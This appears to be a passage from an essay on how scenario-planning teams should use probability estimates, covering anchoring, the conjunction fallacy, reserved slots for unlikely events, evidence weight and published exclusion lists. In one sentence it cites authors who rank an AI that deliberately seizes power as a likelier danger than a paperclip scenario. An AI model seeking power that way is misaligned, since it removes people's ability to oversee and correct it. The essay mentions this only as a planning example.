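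The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes. A real workshop can last several days, and its members may talk one another into or out of extreme values. The experiment also measured only how wide people made their ranges. A wider range is more likely to include what happens, but anyone can make a range wide enough to do that. The result for house prices is still good evidence that the wording matters, and changing one word takes a workshop almost no effort.

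### The case for estimating anyway

A team that leaves out numbers still judges how likely events are. If it picks three events from a list of thirty, it has some idea which of them could happen, and without figures nobody can challenge that idea or check it later. Jefferson, for example, writes that at Shell in March 1976 he had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported this view. The scenario book of June 1978 did include a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, as a political "accident", and the Shah fell in early 1979.

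Leaving out probabilities had not made the team much more open to an event most members doubted. Suppose they had given numbers, and Jefferson had said 30% while his colleagues said 3%. His colleagues might still have disagreed with him, but they would have had to explain a tenfold difference.

A numerical estimate can also keep an unlikely event on the list. People who agree that an export stop is "unlikely" may mean anything from 1% to 30%, and a minister who hears only that word can easily dismiss the risk. An estimate of 8% is harder to dismiss when the stockpile is worth its cost at any probability above 6.7%.

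Stories also distort judgement in ways that probability estimates can correct. Montgomery and Nelson argue that frightening scenarios lead people to confuse what is possible with what is likely. Adding details makes this worse. "Thieves take a leading model" must be at least as likely as "foreign agents bribe an engineer to smuggle out a leading model in 2028", because the second event is an example of the first. But the second can seem more likely because it fits a story readers already know. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and a well-written scenario gives readers many chances to make it.

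Ignoring probability altogether can be disastrous. Montgomery and Nelson describe the "one percent doctrine", which treats a 1% chance that a threat is real as a certainty, and blame it for excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. Under this rule, an event with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 50 counts as a loss of 50 instead of 0.5. It would rank above everything on the government's list, where the largest expected loss is 24.

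The psychologist John Carroll found in 1978 that merely imagining an event can raise the probability people give it. Scenario exercises can also change the range of values people think likely. In experiments by Paul Schoemaker (1993) and by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), participants gave a best estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, both before and after a simulated exercise. The researchers treated a change in the range's width as a change in how uncertain participants felt.

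Such changes can be welcome if people were overconfident before. But a story contains no new evidence that its events will happen, so a reader who finds them likelier afterwards may have been misled. A scenario team cannot prevent this by refusing to give probabilities, because readers will form their own estimates and vivid writing will influence them. The team might do better to print an estimate next to the story and explain where it came from.

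### Safeguards and what they cost

Much of the narrowing comes from how planners use estimates, such as applying a cut-off or treating a missing estimate as zero, and they can change these habits and still use estimates. Anchoring is harder to avoid because it begins as soon as someone sees a figure. The simplest protection is to finish the list of candidate events before anyone estimates their probabilities. This takes longer because the team has to describe many events that it will later drop. People who have spent a week imagining an event may also overrate its chances, so someone else should make the estimates, preferably from a short description rather than a finished story.

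A team can also reserve a place for an unlikely event. Suppose the government has room for three events. It gives two places to A and F, the events for which preparation is worth most, and reserves the third for an event with a chance below 10%. It chooses the halt in chip exports (B), because preparing for it would avoid a far larger loss than preparing for the agreement (C), the only other candidate. The third place would otherwise have gone to the grid attack (D). The value of preparing is 4.3 for D and 3.6 for B, so the reservation lowers the total value of preparing by 0.7.

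The place reserved for an unlikely scenario could easily go to the most exotic one. Montgomery and Nelson complain that a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips draws attention away from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. They prefer unlikely scenarios whose lessons apply to other situations. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients and that state and federal governments would clash over policy. Those lessons would be useful in almost any epidemic.

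Their other, riskier test is to avoid scenarios that need "heroic assumptions" about technology, including machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. They gave this advice in November 2020. A planner who followed it then would probably have ruled out AI that can complete 12-hour software tasks, which leading models could do about half the time by February 2026. A better rule for AI might be to allow one large technical advance in a scenario and keep everything else realistic, including how slowly governments buy and test new systems.

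Asking for surprising outcomes takes little effort, but some of them will be absurd, as the COVID answers suggest, so someone has to check that each has a believable mechanism. Anchoring gives planners a reason to ask for surprising outcomes before probable ones, although the experiment did not test the order.

Stating how much evidence lies behind each estimate also helps. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate this with a woman invited to bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players very well and expects a close match. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She could give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet she might be willing to bet only on the first. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight.

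For the export stop, the government could write "8%, based on five experts' opinions, none of them from the insurance industry". Readers could then see how easily the figure could change and whom to ask next. A bare number can look more solid than it is. Montgomery and Nelson recall that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called the statement "complete gibberish".

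The drawback is that weight is itself a judgement, and nobody can score it as they can score a forecast. Officials who dislike an event may use "weak evidence" as an excuse to drop it. Derbyshire and colleagues instead suggest building scenarios around the important factors whose outcomes have the least evidence behind them. This protects unfamiliar events but could reward a team for not doing its research, so the team should first spend a few days looking for existing evidence.

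Finally, planners can publish what they excluded and why. The Centre for Future Generations published its rules for combining events, so readers can see that it left out some futures for reasons other than likelihood. Governments risk more by publishing their exclusions. A list of attacks for which a country has no plan could help its enemies, and ministers may not want to explain later why they dismissed something that happened. A confidential list, open to auditors or a parliamentary committee, would avoid the first problem and much of the second.

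Even a confidential list of excluded events would let planners check their judgement. Suppose they exclude thirty independent events, each with an estimated 3% chance of happening during the period. If the estimates are right, about one of the events should happen, and the chance of three or more is only 6%. If three do happen, the planners have good reason to think they have been underestimating unlikely events, and should look again at the other 27.
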